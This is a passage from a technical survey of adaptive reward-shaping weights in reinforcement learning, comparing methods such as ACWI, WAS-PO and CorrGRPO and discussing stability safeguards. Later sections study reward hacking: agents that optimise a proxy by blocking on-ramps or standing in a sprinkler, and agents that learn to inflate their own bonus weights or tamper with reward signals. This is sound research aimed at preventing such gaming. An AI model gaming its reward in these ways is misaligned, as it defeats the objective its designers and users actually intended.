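*MVR* (2026) uses correlation to check a shaping term, not to set its weight. The term comes from videos of the agent filmed from several angles. On a sitting task, the term correlated strongly with success but only at 0.22 with the per-step task reward. Setting the weight by correlation with that reward would have given little weight to a term that tracked success closely. The choice of what to correlate the bonus with can therefore matter as much as the method for adjusting the weight. The paper also suggests that the shaped reward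 leaves the best policy approximately unchanged because it ranks successful attempts in the same order, but a ranking of attempts the agent has already made can't rule out a behaviour with a higher reward that it hasn't tried.

Two methods for language models use the correlations between rewards. Both build on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's total reward with the group's average. The total may combine rewards for accuracy, format and length.

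Olaleye, Meribe and Adepoju (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, are concerned that combining correlated rewards counts their shared part more than once. If short answers also tend to be accurate, a reward for accuracy partly rewards brevity. Their method, WAS-PO, removes the correlations between the standardised rewards before applying the designer's weights.

This can turn a reward into a penalty. For two rewards with weights a and b, where a is larger, the effective weight of the second becomes negative when their correlation exceeds

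2ab/(a² + b²)

With weights of 1 and 0.3, the threshold is a correlation of 0.55. At a correlation of 0.98, the effective weights are 2.94 and −2.01. In a mathematics experiment with nearly identical rewards for accuracy and format, the format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13 during training. ACWI's weights stay positive, so it can't reverse a bonus in this way, but it also can't fully remove a harmful one.

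Olaleye and colleagues tested WAS-PO on tool calling, where a model must choose a software function and fill in its inputs. They compared it with GDPO, a variant of GRPO that standardises each reward separately and then adds them up. With three or four rewards, WAS-PO reached a higher training reward in all ten paired runs, by almost 4% on average. But on problems outside the training set, its accuracy was slightly, though not significantly, lower with three rewards. It was 0.03 lower with four, but they evaluated only two seeds in that case. With two rewards, even its training reward was lower than GDPO's. WAS-PO also standardises rewards over the whole batch instead of for each prompt, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of removing the correlations.

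It estimated the correlations from 32 answers per batch and averaged them over time. According to Olaleye and colleagues' error bound, noise in the estimates could be as large as the correction for much of training. The bound is loose, so the actual error may be much smaller, but it grows quickly when two rewards are nearly identical.

Unlike ACWI, *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) leaves the relative weights of the rewards alone and uses their correlations to set the size of the update. Standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the total reward, so a reward with a large numerical range can dominate the result. In one of the paper's examples, a single reward accounts for 91% of the total variance. CorrGRPO instead divides by the square root of the sum of all the pairwise correlations, including each reward's correlation of 1 with itself.

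For two rewards with correlation ρ, the divisor is √(2 + 2ρ). It is 2 when the rewards are perfectly correlated, 1.41 when they are uncorrelated, and 1 when ρ = −0.5, so the same difference in total reward produces an update twice as large at ρ = −0.5 as at ρ = 1. Hu and colleagues trained models of four sizes to write code, with seven rewards for things like valid syntax, passing all the tests and running fast. Averaged over four benchmarks, the share of programs that passed all the tests was 0.8 to 4.2 percentage points higher than with GRPO. On the 228 test problems from the dataset used for training, the largest model solved 55, compared with 36 under GRPO, but the smallest solved 9, compared with 7.

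## Keeping adapted weights stable

A weight adjusted during training can fail in ways that a fixed weight can't. It can follow chance patterns in a small batch or get stuck at the edge of its range. The weight and the policy can keep overcorrecting for each other, so that both oscillate. If a method determines only the relative sizes of the weights, as ACWI's correlation does, their overall scale can drift.

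### How hard the anchor pulls

ACWI's anchor adds λ · mean[(log β(s) − log β_0)²] to the loss. When β_0 = 1, the logarithm penalizes halving a weight as much as doubling it. A plain squared difference would give a penalty of 1 for doubling the weight and only 0.25 for halving it, so it would do little to stop the weight from collapsing toward zero.

With λ = 0.001, the anchor is very weak. In the earlier batch of four transitions, the weights moved from 1 to 0.1, 0.1, 2 and 1. Their squared logarithms are 5.30, 5.30, 0.48 and 0, which average 2.77, so the penalty is about 0.0028. The same move raises the correlation from −0.71 to +0.51, which lowers the loss by 1.22, about 440 times the penalty. λ would have to be about 0.44 to cancel that gain.

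Nguyen and Nguyen give noise in the correlation as one reason for the anchor. But in a batch of 20 episodes, that noise could be about 40 times the anchor's largest penalty, which applies when every weight is at the floor of 0.1. The anchor may still help over many batches, because it always pulls the weights toward the same value, while chance correlations push them in different directions and partly cancel.

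The anchor matters most when every return in a batch is zero, because nothing else in the loss then acts on β. How fast the weights move back to β_0 depends on the optimiser. Nguyen and Nguyen write the update as plain gradient descent, which takes small steps when the gradient is small. An optimiser such as Adam, which rescales each step by the recent size of the gradients, would bring the weights back much sooner.

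The anchor also influences the overall level of the weights, which the correlation does not determine. The anchor's penalty is lowest when the geometric mean of the weights equals β_0. For the four transitions, this would require weights of about 0.27, 0.27, 5.3 and 2.7, with the same correlation as before. Two of these exceed ACWI's ceiling of 2, so the bounds determine the level in this example.

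A designer could choose the strength of an anchor more systematically. For agents that must withstand disturbances, *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a fixed regularisation weight as a Lagrange multiplier that never changes, and proposes learning the multiplier from an explicit constraint. In ACWI, the designer could limit how far the weights may move from β_0 on average, and the program would raise λ only when they exceeded that limit.

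### Bounds and gradient clipping

ACWI keeps its adapted weight between 0.1 and 2, however misleading a batch is. The bonus is also multiplied by a constant α = 0.001, so its total multiplier stays between 0.0001 and 0.002.

Bounding the weight may exclude the right value, as it does when a bonus is harmful and should be switched off. The bounds also depend on tuning, which adaptive weights are supposed to avoid. Nguyen and Nguyen used the same range for their fixed-weight agents because it had worked best in preliminary tuning.

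Hard bounds can also leave a weight stuck at a limit. ACWI clamps the network's output to the allowed range, and a standard clamp has zero gradient beyond its limits. If the raw output for some state falls below log 0.1, neither the correlation nor the anchor can raise it directly. The weight recovers only if updates for other states happen to shift the shared parameters. This might contribute to the late collapse toward 0.1 in DoorKey and RedBlueDoors, and plotting the raw outputs would show whether it does. A smooth squashing function, such as a sigmoid, has no completely flat region, although its gradient also becomes small near the limits.

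A coefficient that reaches its lower bound can still rise again. *CARE-WM* (2026) trains world models, networks that predict the results of actions, and adjusts the weight of a regularisation term in their loss. The weight falls when a measured discrepancy is below a tolerance band and rises when it is above the band. In one run on a task called Two-Room, the weight fell from 0.09 to its lower bound of 0.005. When the discrepancy rose above the band at epochs 27 and 28, the weight climbed to about 0.018 before falling again. This is a loss weight rather than a reward weight, but anyone adapting β could check for the same recovery.

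Gradient clipping limits how much one batch can change the weights. If the gradient g is longer than a limit c, the program shortens it:

g ← g · min(1, c/‖g‖)

Gradient clipping is useful for a correlation loss because the correlation divides by the standard deviation of the weighted bonuses. When the bonuses in a batch are nearly equal, that divisor is close to zero and the gradient can become very large. ACWI uses c = 1 and a learning rate of 0.0005, so under plain gradient descent the network's parameters move by at most 0.0005 per round. Clipping does not change the gradient's direction, so a thousand rounds of misleading gradients that all point the same way can still move the parameters by 0.5.

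### Slower updates

Updating the weight less often than the policy, as ACWI does, gives the policy time to respond before the next change. The drawback is that a harmful weight also stays in place longer. Bahrpeyma found no general result relating how fast shaping changes to the stability or speed of learning, so designers choose the rate by experiment.

A moving average slows the weight in a different way, by blending each new target with the current value:

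β ← ρβ + (1 − ρ)β_target

With ρ = 0.9, averaging reduces the standard deviation of independent noise in the target to about 23% of its original value. But if the best weight changes permanently, β takes 22 updates to move 90% of the way to the new value. *JudgePanel* (2026), which trains a language model to judge answers, clips its target weights to a range before averaging them in this way.

A program can also penalise movement away from earlier or default weights. Yuh and Jain (2026) did this in *A Personalized and Adaptive Intelligent Tutoring System for Psychomotor Learning*, for a program that teaches people to land a simulated drone. Before each attempt, the program decides whether to help with the controls and what tone of feedback to give. Its reward combines three objectives: the learner's confidence should match their skill, their mental workload should suit their performance,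 and they should advance to the next stage of learning.

After each block of ten attempts, the program computes target weights that favour the least satisfied objective. It then adjusts the actual weights w to reduce

KL(w ‖ w_target) + c · KL(w ‖ w_prior)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. It applies here because the three weights are positive and add up to 1. That constraint also fixes their overall level, but they can't all shrink together. This would be a serious limitation for shaping bonuses, because the designer often wants every bonus to fade.

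Yuh and Jain set c to only 0.01 so that the weights could adapt quickly. If the prior weights are equal and the program fully minimises the loss, the penalty divides the logarithm of the ratio between any two target weights by 1.01. Suppose a learner's confidence misses its target by 10 points and their workload misses by 12. The squared errors are 100 and 144, so the published scaling factor of 0.25 gives a target ratio of e^11, or about 60,000 to 1 in favour of workload. The penalty reduces it to about 54,000 to 1. Only the learning rate and the number of gradient steps could restrain the weights substantially, since they may stop the weights before they reach the minimum.

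In a study with 40 participants, the main priority changed from one block to the next for 16. Some of these changes may reflect real progress, and others may be noise from averaging over ten attempts. Everyone trained with the same value of c, so the study can't show what the penalty contributed. Yuh and Jain also note that they can't tell whether the change in priority helped those 16 participants.

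### Multipliers that overshoot

While the mixed policy performs worse than the task-only policy, EIPO raises its multiplier α to weaken the bonus. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes such a multiplier as a learned penalty for violating a constraint, and warns that the penalty and the policy can oscillate.

This happens because the multiplier α adds up past shortfalls. It keeps growing until the shortfall disappears, so it is near its highest when the policy catches up. Suppose the mixed policy is 10 points behind and α starts at 2, the value at which the shortfall would stay constant. Each unit of α above 2 reduces the shortfall by 1 point per update, and each unit below 2 increases it by 1 point. With a step size κ of 0.1, the policy catches up after six updates, but by then α is about 6. The surplus then grows to 16 points before α falls far enough to stop it. In the meantime,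 the agent explores less than the constraint would allow.

A smaller step size makes α swing less but prolongs the harm from the bonus. With κ = 0.01, α peaks at about 3, and the policy takes 16 updates to catch up.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, borrowed a remedy from control engineering. For a shortfall d_t, their rule has the form

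α_t = max(0, K_I Σd + K_P d_t + K_D max(0, d_t − d_{t−1}))

The sum alone is the ordinary multiplier. The proportional term K_P d_t responds to the current shortfall and vanishes as soon as the shortfall does. The derivative term acts only when the shortfall is growing. In the example with κ = 0.1, adding a proportional term with K_P = 0.5 reduces the largest surplus from 16 points to under 3. However, the designer has to choose two more constants. Stooke and colleagues developed the rule for limits on safety costs, so its value for exploration bonuses is an extrapolation.

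If a policy starts far outside its limit, the sum of its violations can become very large before training has had much effect. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) therefore replaces the sum with a moving average. But the average falls back to zero once the violations stop, so it can't sustain a penalty that the policy needs permanently. Stooke and colleagues keep the ordinary sum in their rule because it can sustain such a penalty.

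### Which safeguards have been tested

Nguyen and Nguyen report no runs without the anchor, the bounds, or gradient clipping. Their fixed-weight agent with β = 1 shows how ACWI would perform if its weights never left the reference value. Comparing ACWI with this agent tests adaptation as a whole, so it can't show which safeguard keeps the adaptation stable.

Bahrpeyma recommends an ablation that freezes the adaptation, to separate the benefit of changing the shaping from the benefit of the shaping itself. For ACWI, one could freeze the weight network halfway through training. If the agent did just as well afterwards, the pattern of weights learned so far would be enough, and further changes would only add instability.

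*JudgePanel* reports that adaptive weights beat fixed ones, but that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the moving average. The final value of an adaptive coefficient may be a poor choice for the whole run. In *CARE-WM*, the adaptive coefficient fell far below 0.09 during training, yet lowering a fixed coefficient from 0.09 to 0.05 cut success on Two-Room from 84% to 61%. Similarly, ACWI's late weights near 0.1 don't imply that 0.1 would have been a good weight from the start.

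### A stable weight can still be wrong

An anchor keeps the weight near the designer's guess, which may be bad. In Klassen's row of four states, where any β above 2/3 is harmful, an anchor at β_0 = 1 would hold the weight in the harmful range, even though a plot of β would look steady. Choosing β_0 = 0.5 would avoid the problem, but a designer who knew to choose 0.5 could have fixed the weight at that value instead of adapting it.

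A penalty on the policy's movement typically adds c · KL(π ‖ π_ref) to the loss, where π_ref is a reference policy such as the pretrained model. This penalizes the agent for behaving differently from the reference, whatever the reward weights are. An anchor on β does not limit the policy, which can change completely while β stays the same.

Researchers have tested these policy penalties more directly than the safeguards on weights. In *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator with a reward for rendering legible text, comparing several methods that included Flow-GRPO with and without a KL penalty. The untrained model scored 0.59 on text accuracy and 0.87 on ImageReward, a model of human preferences. Flow-GRPO without the penalty raised text accuracy to 0.93 but lowered the ImageReward score to 0.58. With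 the penalty, the scores were 0.92 and 0.95. The penalty therefore reduced text accuracy only slightly and prevented a loss of quality that the training reward didn't measure.

Zhu and colleagues' own method also uses a reference that slowly follows the current model. When the reference followed quickly, training converged sooner, but the model ended up producing plain text on flat backgrounds. A stronger fixed penalty for moving away from the pretrained model gave better images but slowed learning. They recovered some of the speed by multiplying the penalty by each image's reward, so that poor images could change more freely than good ones.

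*Two is better than one* (2026) found a similar benefit from a KL-based penalty on the policy in a language model trained on two rewards derived from its own outputs. Without the penalty, training collapsed around step 240, and accuracy on mathematics problems fell to 1–2%. Using two rewards delayed the collapse but did not prevent it.

The effect of a policy penalty also depends on the reference the designer chooses. Zhu and colleagues point out that a strong penalty can pull the model toward low-quality images if the reference is weak. Their pretrained model produces much better images with classifier-free guidance, so they use the guided version as the reference. An agent that learns a gridworld from scratch has no such reference, because its initial policy is random. PPO's clipping rule still discourages large changes in one update, but many small updates can move the policy far from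 where it started.

### Old rewards, moving targets and joint normalisation

Even a weight that adapts as intended can cause instability through other parts of the training program. Many algorithms keep past transitions in a replay buffer and learn from them repeatedly. If β has fallen from 1 to 0.1 since the agent collected a transition, the bonus in the stored reward is ten times as large as it would be now.

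Bahrpeyma analyses this problem for potentials that change during training. He separates three goals that people often confuse: keeping the potentials correctly paired so that the invariance proof applies, preserving the reward the agent actually received, and giving the value network a steady target. None of his four options achieves all three without a drawback.

| Option | Correct pairing | Original reward | Steady target | Main cost |
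|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store both potentials with each transition | Yes | Yes | No | Each batch mixes rewards from many versions of the potential |
| Recompute both with the current potential | Only as fixed shaping under that version | No | No | The agent faces a new problem after every update |
| Change the potential only between long training periods, then empty or reweight the buffer | Approximately, within a period | Approximately, within a period | Approximately, within a period | The agent reuses less of its data |
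| Limit how fast the potential changes | Exact only if the program stores both potentials | Approximately | Approximately | Some error remains |

If the potential changes between periods, it has to stay frozen during every update within a period, and returns that span several steps mustn't mix versions of it. Bahrpeyma found no controlled study that compares these options, so the table is based on analysis rather than measured performance.

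When the weight β is learned, the simplest precaution is to store the task reward and the unweighted bonus separately, so that the program can apply the current β whenever it uses a transition. This avoids outdated weights, but the value network's target still changes whenever β does. The stored bonus may also be out of date if it came from an earlier version of a curiosity model.

Algorithms that discard their data after each round, such as PPO, avoid the storage problem, but their value targets still change when β does. Suppose the value network learns from the combined reward, and the bonus averages 0.01 per step at β = 1. With γ = 0.99, the bonus adds about 1 to the value of every state. If β drops to 0.5, the bonus should add only 0.5, so the network overestimates by 0.5 until it catches up. If the error is the same in every state, it affects all actions almost equally and does little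 harm. With state-dependent weights, however, the errors differ between states, and the agent may favour actions that lead to states whose values are out of date.

Agent57's separate value networks reduce this problem because the program uses β only when adding their estimates. Changing β still alters the agent's behaviour, and therefore the returns that both networks have to predict, but not the rewards they learn from. A potential based on the agent's own value estimates makes the feedback more direct, because the network then helps determine its own training reward. According to Bahrpeyma, researchers have analysed this feedback mainly for tables of values, and the results don't cover neural networks that learn from replayed data.

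Normalising the task reward and the bonus together can change the bonus's influence even when its weight, β, is constant. Suppose the program divides each combined reward by the running standard deviation of recent rewards. Before the first success, only bonuses contribute to the standard deviation, which might be 0.01. Once successes are common, it might rise to 0.1, and a bonus of the same size would then count for a tenth as much. Normalisation can also cancel a change in β. If β falls tenfold before the first success, the standard deviation eventually falls tenfold too, which returns the normalised bonus to its earlier size.

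Clipping after normalisation can also distort the balance between the two rewards. If the standard deviation is 0.01, normalisation turns a first task reward of 1 into 100. Clipping at 10 then reduces that reward to a tenth of what it should be relative to a typical bonus, when the agent most needs to learn from it.

Bahrpeyma suggests monitoring the two rewards separately and considering separate normalisation where the size of the shaping term matters. A given β then has a more consistent meaning throughout training. But normalising a curiosity bonus separately also stops it from fading, as in ACWI, so any decline must come from β.

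## How agents come to pursue the bonus instead of the task

Even with a stable weight, an agent can end up pursuing its bonus instead of the task. The bonus may never run out, or it may help with a few tasks and interfere with the rest. A bonus that correlated with success under one policy may stop doing so once the agent maximises it. The agent's behaviour also determines which data the program uses to set the weights. If the task reward is wrong, even a well-adjusted bonus only helps the agent pursue the wrong objective.

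### A bonus that never runs out

Like the bicycle's progress bonus, a curiosity bonus can keep rewarding the agent forever if outcomes are random, because the prediction error never falls to zero. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) tested this problem, known as the noisy-television problem, by putting a television in a simulated maze.

The maze had nine rooms, and the agent started in the one furthest from the goal. It received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise. Agents trained on this reward alone never found the goal, while agents with an added curiosity bonus typically learned to reach it every time. Burda and colleagues then added the television, along with an action that changed the channel at random. This slowed learning drastically, although some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently with enough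 training.

The television seems to have only delayed those agents, but a larger weight on the bonus could have made watching it forever the optimal policy. If watching earns a weighted bonus of b at every step, its total discounted value at γ = 0.99 is 100b, while a reward of 1 at a goal 50 steps away is worth about 0.61. If the episode ends at the goal, and we ignore bonuses on the way there, watching is better whenever b is above about 0.006.

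Burda and colleagues built this maze because they had not seen the problem in their experiments on games. In those experiments, agents trained on curiosity alone still scored higher than a random player in 70% or 75% of 48 Atari games, depending on which features the curiosity model used. The researchers attribute this to game designers making novelty and progress coincide. In *Breakout*, for example, each hit on the wall creates a new pattern of bricks, and running out of lives brings back a wall the agent has seen many times. In *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*, however, curious agents did worse than random ones.

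A prediction can also stay wrong without any randomness. If a hidden timer opens a door, an agent that can't see the timer may find the door as unpredictable as a coin flip. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) lists several sources of prediction error: too few similar examples, random outcomes, missing information or a model that is too simple, and a training procedure that fails to find the best model. Only error from too few examples is useful as an exploration bonus, but in practice the error comes from a mixture of these sources.

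According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), the first proposed remedy dates from 1991 and rewards a fall in prediction error instead of the error itself. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) develops this idea and tests it on a 30-by-30 grid. Half of the cells are predictable, and each cell in the other half shows 200 new random binary pixels on every visit. The best prediction for each random pixel is 0.5, which leaves a total error of √200 × 0.5, or about 7.07, however long the model trains. A bonus equal to the error would therefore remain at about 7.07 per visit, while a bonus for improvement would average zero once the model stopped improving. The experiment measures how well the model predicts the 450 predictable cells, so it tests whether the agent learns about its environment, not whether it completes a task.

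ICM, the curiosity module that ACWI uses, has a different defence against distractions. It learns its features by predicting which action the agent took between two states, so the features should leave out whatever the agent can't affect. This works for a television that flickers by itself, but not for one the agent controls with a remote, as in Burda and colleagues' maze, because the agent's actions then affect the screen.

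RND makes predictions only about the current state, so a random next state adds no error. But a screen of random pixels may be new on every visit, since 200 binary pixels allow about 10^60 different screens. *Curiosity-Critic* therefore includes two versions of RND in its comparison, one that receives the agent's position and one that receives the pixels.

Other methods try to measure the noise and leave it out of the bonus. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* estimates how much of the prediction error is irreducible. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022) gives the prediction model a representation computed after the outcome, which helps it separate novelty from noise, including noise the agent causes.

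All of these methods distinguish what the agent can learn from what it can't, but they don't account for whether the learning is relevant to the task. An agent in a large building full of predictable but irrelevant rooms can still keep exploring until it has seen them all.

An adaptive weight could in principle make that distinction. ACWI could lower β in front of the television once its batches contain successes that the television doesn't precede. But the floor on β and the standardised errors would leave at least a small bonus for watching it. None of Nguyen and Nguyen's five tasks includes a comparable source of noise, so their results don't show how ACWI would perform with one.

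### A bonus that helps in a few games

A bonus can also suit the task it was designed for but hurt performance on others. *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2021) compared four bonuses on 60 Atari games. Two were based on approximate visit counts (from the models CTS and PixelCNN), and the others were ICM and RND. Earlier studies had combined such bonuses with different learning algorithms and amounts of training, which made it hard to tell what caused the improvements. In this comparison, every agent used Rainbow, which combines several improvements to Q-learning, and trained for 200 million frames.

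The comparison also included two exploration methods that don't change the reward. An ε-greedy agent usually takes the action with the highest estimated value but sometimes picks one at random. NoisyNets adds random noise to the parameters of the agent's network.

Ali Taïga and colleagues tuned each bonus on *Montezuma's Revenge*, as is usual in exploration research. The best weight was 0.00005 for RND and 0.1 for the PixelCNN bonus, a 2,000-fold difference that partly reflects the bonuses' different scales. On that game, agents trained with RND or either count-based bonus scored about 5,000 points, far more than ε-greedy, while agents trained with ICM did only slightly better than the agents without a bonus.

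In the six other games that researchers class as hard to explore because of their sparse rewards, the bonuses did about as well as ε-greedy, except in *Gravitar*, where they did worse. Across all 60 games, gains in some roughly offset losses in others, and methods that did well on *Montezuma's Revenge* tended to do worse on the rest. The table shows scores after 50 million frames in several games with large differences.

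| Game | ε-greedy | CTS counts | RND | ICM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 553 | 2,550 | 2,790 | 1,161 |
| *Private Eye* | 128 | 949 | 320 | 12,156 |
| *Seaquest* | 4,916 | 19,228 | 5,037 | 3,332 |
| *Gravitar* | 1,148 | 636 | 991 | 951 |
| *Chopper Command* | 6,438 | 6,505 | 2,087 | 5,840 |
| *Robotank* | 62 | 5 | 62 | 61 |
| *Elevator Action* | 55,982 | 0 | 66,996 | 58,349 |

No bonus consistently helps or hurts in these games. CTS counts nearly quadrupled the score in *Seaquest* but ruined it in *Robotank* and *Elevator Action*, where RND did no harm. RND cut the score by two-thirds in *Chopper Command*, where CTS counts made almost no difference.

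Tuning on *Montezuma's Revenge* may have produced bonus weights that were too large for easier games, so Ali Taïga and colleagues tuned two bonuses, CTS and RND, again on five other games. Scores on those five improved, but neither bonus did better on easy games outside the set. Training for a billion frames didn't help much either. In the hard games most scores levelled off or fell, and only RND on *Montezuma's Revenge* clearly benefited.

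Chen and colleagues' results for RND with PPO showed the same mix of gains and losses, so the problem is not specific to Rainbow.

The reason the bonuses hurt is less clear. An earlier version of the study, *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2019), attributes the harm to bonuses "skewing the reward landscape". It notes that NoisyNets, which optimises the true reward, consistently matched ε-greedy on a set of mostly easy games and sometimes beat it. This suggests the bonus changed the optimum. But a fading bonus can also slow learning by giving the value network a moving target, and game scores alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

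*Incentivizing Exploration In Reinforcement Learning With Deep Predictive Models* (2015) reports that exploration bonuses lowered the score in *Q\*bert*. It explains that the environment changed too dramatically for the prediction model to adapt quickly, so almost every state received nearly the same bonus. A uniform bonus does not favor any state over another, but if the episode ends when the agent dies, it rewards staying alive. At γ = 0.99, a weighted bonus of 0.05 per step has a discounted total of 5 for an agent that survives indefinitely, so the agent could gain more by avoiding a risky move than from the few points the move might earn.

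The benefit of a bonus also depends on the learning algorithm. In preliminary tests with PPO, Burda and colleagues found that an untuned curiosity bonus improved scores in four of five sparse Atari games. Ali Taïga and colleagues suggest that Rainbow may gain less because it already replays important transitions more often, so it can learn from a rare success without a bonus to make the agent repeat it. Researchers had also classed some games as hard because an older algorithm failed at them. If a designer upgrades the algorithm but keeps the bonus, the bonus may stop helping and still do harm. Methods such as EIPO address this problem most directly by weakening a bonus when task return suffers.

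### A correlation that breaks under optimisation

A designer may choose a reward because it usually correlates with the real objective. In normal traffic, for example, a higher average speed means shorter journeys. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, trained simulated autonomous cars to maximise average speed among human drivers. The cars learned to block the on-ramps, which let highway traffic move freely while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. Average speed rose, but so did total commuting time. Human drivers almost never block a ramp, so nothing in their behaviour showed that average speed could rise while journeys got longer.

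Laidlaw and colleagues derived a limit on how much damage such a proxy can do. They assume that the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation r across the states and actions that an old policy visits. They then ask what a new policy's gain in proxy reward implies about its gain in true reward, measuring both gains in standard deviations under the old policy.

Let Z̃ be the proxy reward and Z the true reward, each standardized to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the old policy, and let r be their correlation under that policy. Then the difference D = Z̃ − rZ has mean 0 and variance 1 + r² − 2r² = 1 − r² under the old policy.

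The new policy visits states and actions with frequencies μ_new instead of μ_old. The average of D under the new policy equals the proxy gain minus r times the true gain. It also equals the sum of D(μ_new − μ_old) over all states and actions, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits this sum:

proxy gain − r × true gain ≤ √(1 − r²) × √χ²

where χ² is the sum of (μ_new − μ_old)²/μ_old and measures how far the visits have moved. Rearranging gives the bound:

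true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²))/r

Suppose r = 0.7 and the new policy gains 2 standard deviations on the proxy. If χ² = 4, the true gain is at least (2 − 1.43)/0.7, or about 0.8. If χ² = 16, the lower bound is (2 − 2.86)/0.7, or about −1.2, so the true reward may have fallen even though the proxy gain is the same. The lower bound reaches zero when χ² is about 7.8.

χ² rises quickly when a rare action becomes more common, because the formula divides by the action's old frequency. If an action goes from 1% of the agent's time to 21%, and the other actions keep the same proportions relative to one another, χ² is about 4. If the action reaches 41%, χ² is about 16. An initially rare behaviour, such as blocking an on-ramp, can therefore make χ² too large for the guarantee to be useful before it becomes the agent's main activity.

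Although the bound divides by r, a weaker correlation lowers the maximum gain it can guarantee. A second result shows that, for a given χ², the guaranteed gain can't exceed √χ² × (1 − √(1 − r²))/r. With χ² = 4, that limit is about 0.8 for a correlation of 0.7 and 0.3 for a correlation of 0.3.

The bound suggests training on the proxy with a penalty proportional to √χ². Laidlaw and colleagues tested this approach in five environments. In the pandemic simulator, the proxy left out the political cost of some decisions. In the glucose simulator, the proxy prioritized saving money on insulin. For the chatbot, a small reward model was the proxy and a larger one represented the true reward. In the tomato gridworld, a robot could stand in a sprinkler, where all the plants appeared watered. The table shows median true rewards, where higher is better.

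| Environment | Old policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with χ² penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | Not run |
| Tomato gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Every policy trained with the penalty improved on the old one, whereas maximising the proxy alone always made the policy worse. In the pandemic simulator, though, the penalised policy improved only about a ninth as much as one trained on the true reward. The comparison also uses the true reward to pick the best penalty strength for each environment, and a designer who needs a proxy may not be able to measure that reward.

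Penalising changes in the agent's actions, as KL penalties usually do, was less reliable than penalising changes in the states it reaches. In the glucose and pandemic simulators, action penalties produced essentially no improvement over the old policy. Giving slightly less insulin at each step barely changes the agent's actions, but the effects accumulate and can take the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that gives a single response, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent, which may explain why action penalties work reasonably well there.

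The bound doesn't apply directly to ACWI. The proof requires a true reward that depends only on the state and action, but ACWI correlates a bonus with the task return that follows it, which also depends on what the agent does next. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the top of the ladder has a high return under a policy that goes on to fetch the key. A policy that climbs the ladder and stays there spends more time in a state that used to lead to success, but earns nothing.

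The bound also requires a fixed proxy, whereas ICM's prediction errors change during training. ACWI fits β to the same batch it uses to measure the correlation, so the measured correlation is likely to be too high. Most importantly, the bound covers only states and actions that the old policy sometimes visited, while an exploration bonus is meant to take the agent to new ones.

A similar bound would hold for a bonus that correlates with the old policy's advantage, which is the expected return after taking an action in a state minus the expected return from that state. Apart from a constant factor, the gain in task return equals the average of these advantages over the states and actions the new policy visits. Each advantage is fixed, so it can replace the true reward in the derivation. This is another reason to subtract the expected return before computing ACWI's correlation, although the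 bonus would still have to stay fixed and the agent would still have to remain in familiar states.

### When the policy collects the data for its own weights

ACWI sets its weights using data from the current policy, so a route the agent has barely tried can look worthless. Suppose a maze has two corridors. The agent already succeeds on 20% of its trips down the left one. The right one leads to a larger reward, but the agent succeeds on only 1% of its trips there until it has practised.

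If a batch includes 20 trips to the right, there is an 82% chance that all of them fail. The loss then tends to lower the weights in the right corridor, and with a smaller bonus the agent goes there less often. Once it makes only 5 trips per batch, the chance that all of them fail rises to 95%. The agent may therefore abandon the better route before practising it enough to find out what it is worth.

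The anchor may not bring the agent back to a route it has stopped taking. Nguyen and Nguyen average the anchor's penalty over the states in the current batch, so it directly affects only the states that the agent still visits. Updates for those states can also change the weights at other states through the network's shared parameters, but they could raise or lower them.

Some features of ACWI work against this loop. The agent makes few predictions about a corridor it rarely visits, so its unweighted bonus there may stay high, and the floor on β preserves at least part of it. But if β falls from 1 to 0.1, the unweighted bonus must be ten times as large to have the same effect. PPO's loss also rewards some randomness in the policy, which makes occasional visits more likely. Agent57 has a stronger safeguard because it often chooses the weight at random.

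The published experiments don't show how serious the loop is. By Nguyen and Nguyen's description, none of their tasks offers both a small, easy success and a larger, harder one. Early exploration under ACWI differs slightly from exploration under the best fixed weight. They interpret this as ACWI beginning to make useful distinctions between states, but a few lucky successes could produce the same pattern.

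### Can an agent learn to influence its own weights?

In the two-corridor example, the agent affects its bonus weights by accident. It might also learn to raise them, because larger weights bring larger bonuses. For instance, an agent that was about to succeed could first do something surprising. The bonus would then precede a high return, the program would raise β in that state, and the same behaviour would receive a larger bonus in later batches.

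Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, study a more general version of this problem, in which a learning system benefits from changing the data it will receive later. They call an incentive present if the behaviour would improve performance, revealed if the system would learn the behaviour given enough capacity and training, and pursued if the system actually behaves that way. They cite Everitt and Hutter (2019) for their definition of a present incentive, and earlier work by Everitt and Hutter on systems that tamper with human-generated reward signals.

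In one test, a program predicts two random numbers that both average zero. The best prediction for each is zero. But if the program predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number becomes perfectly predictable at the next step. Predicting just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now and removes the first number's variance from the next error, so it lowers the total expected error whenever that variance is above 0.25.

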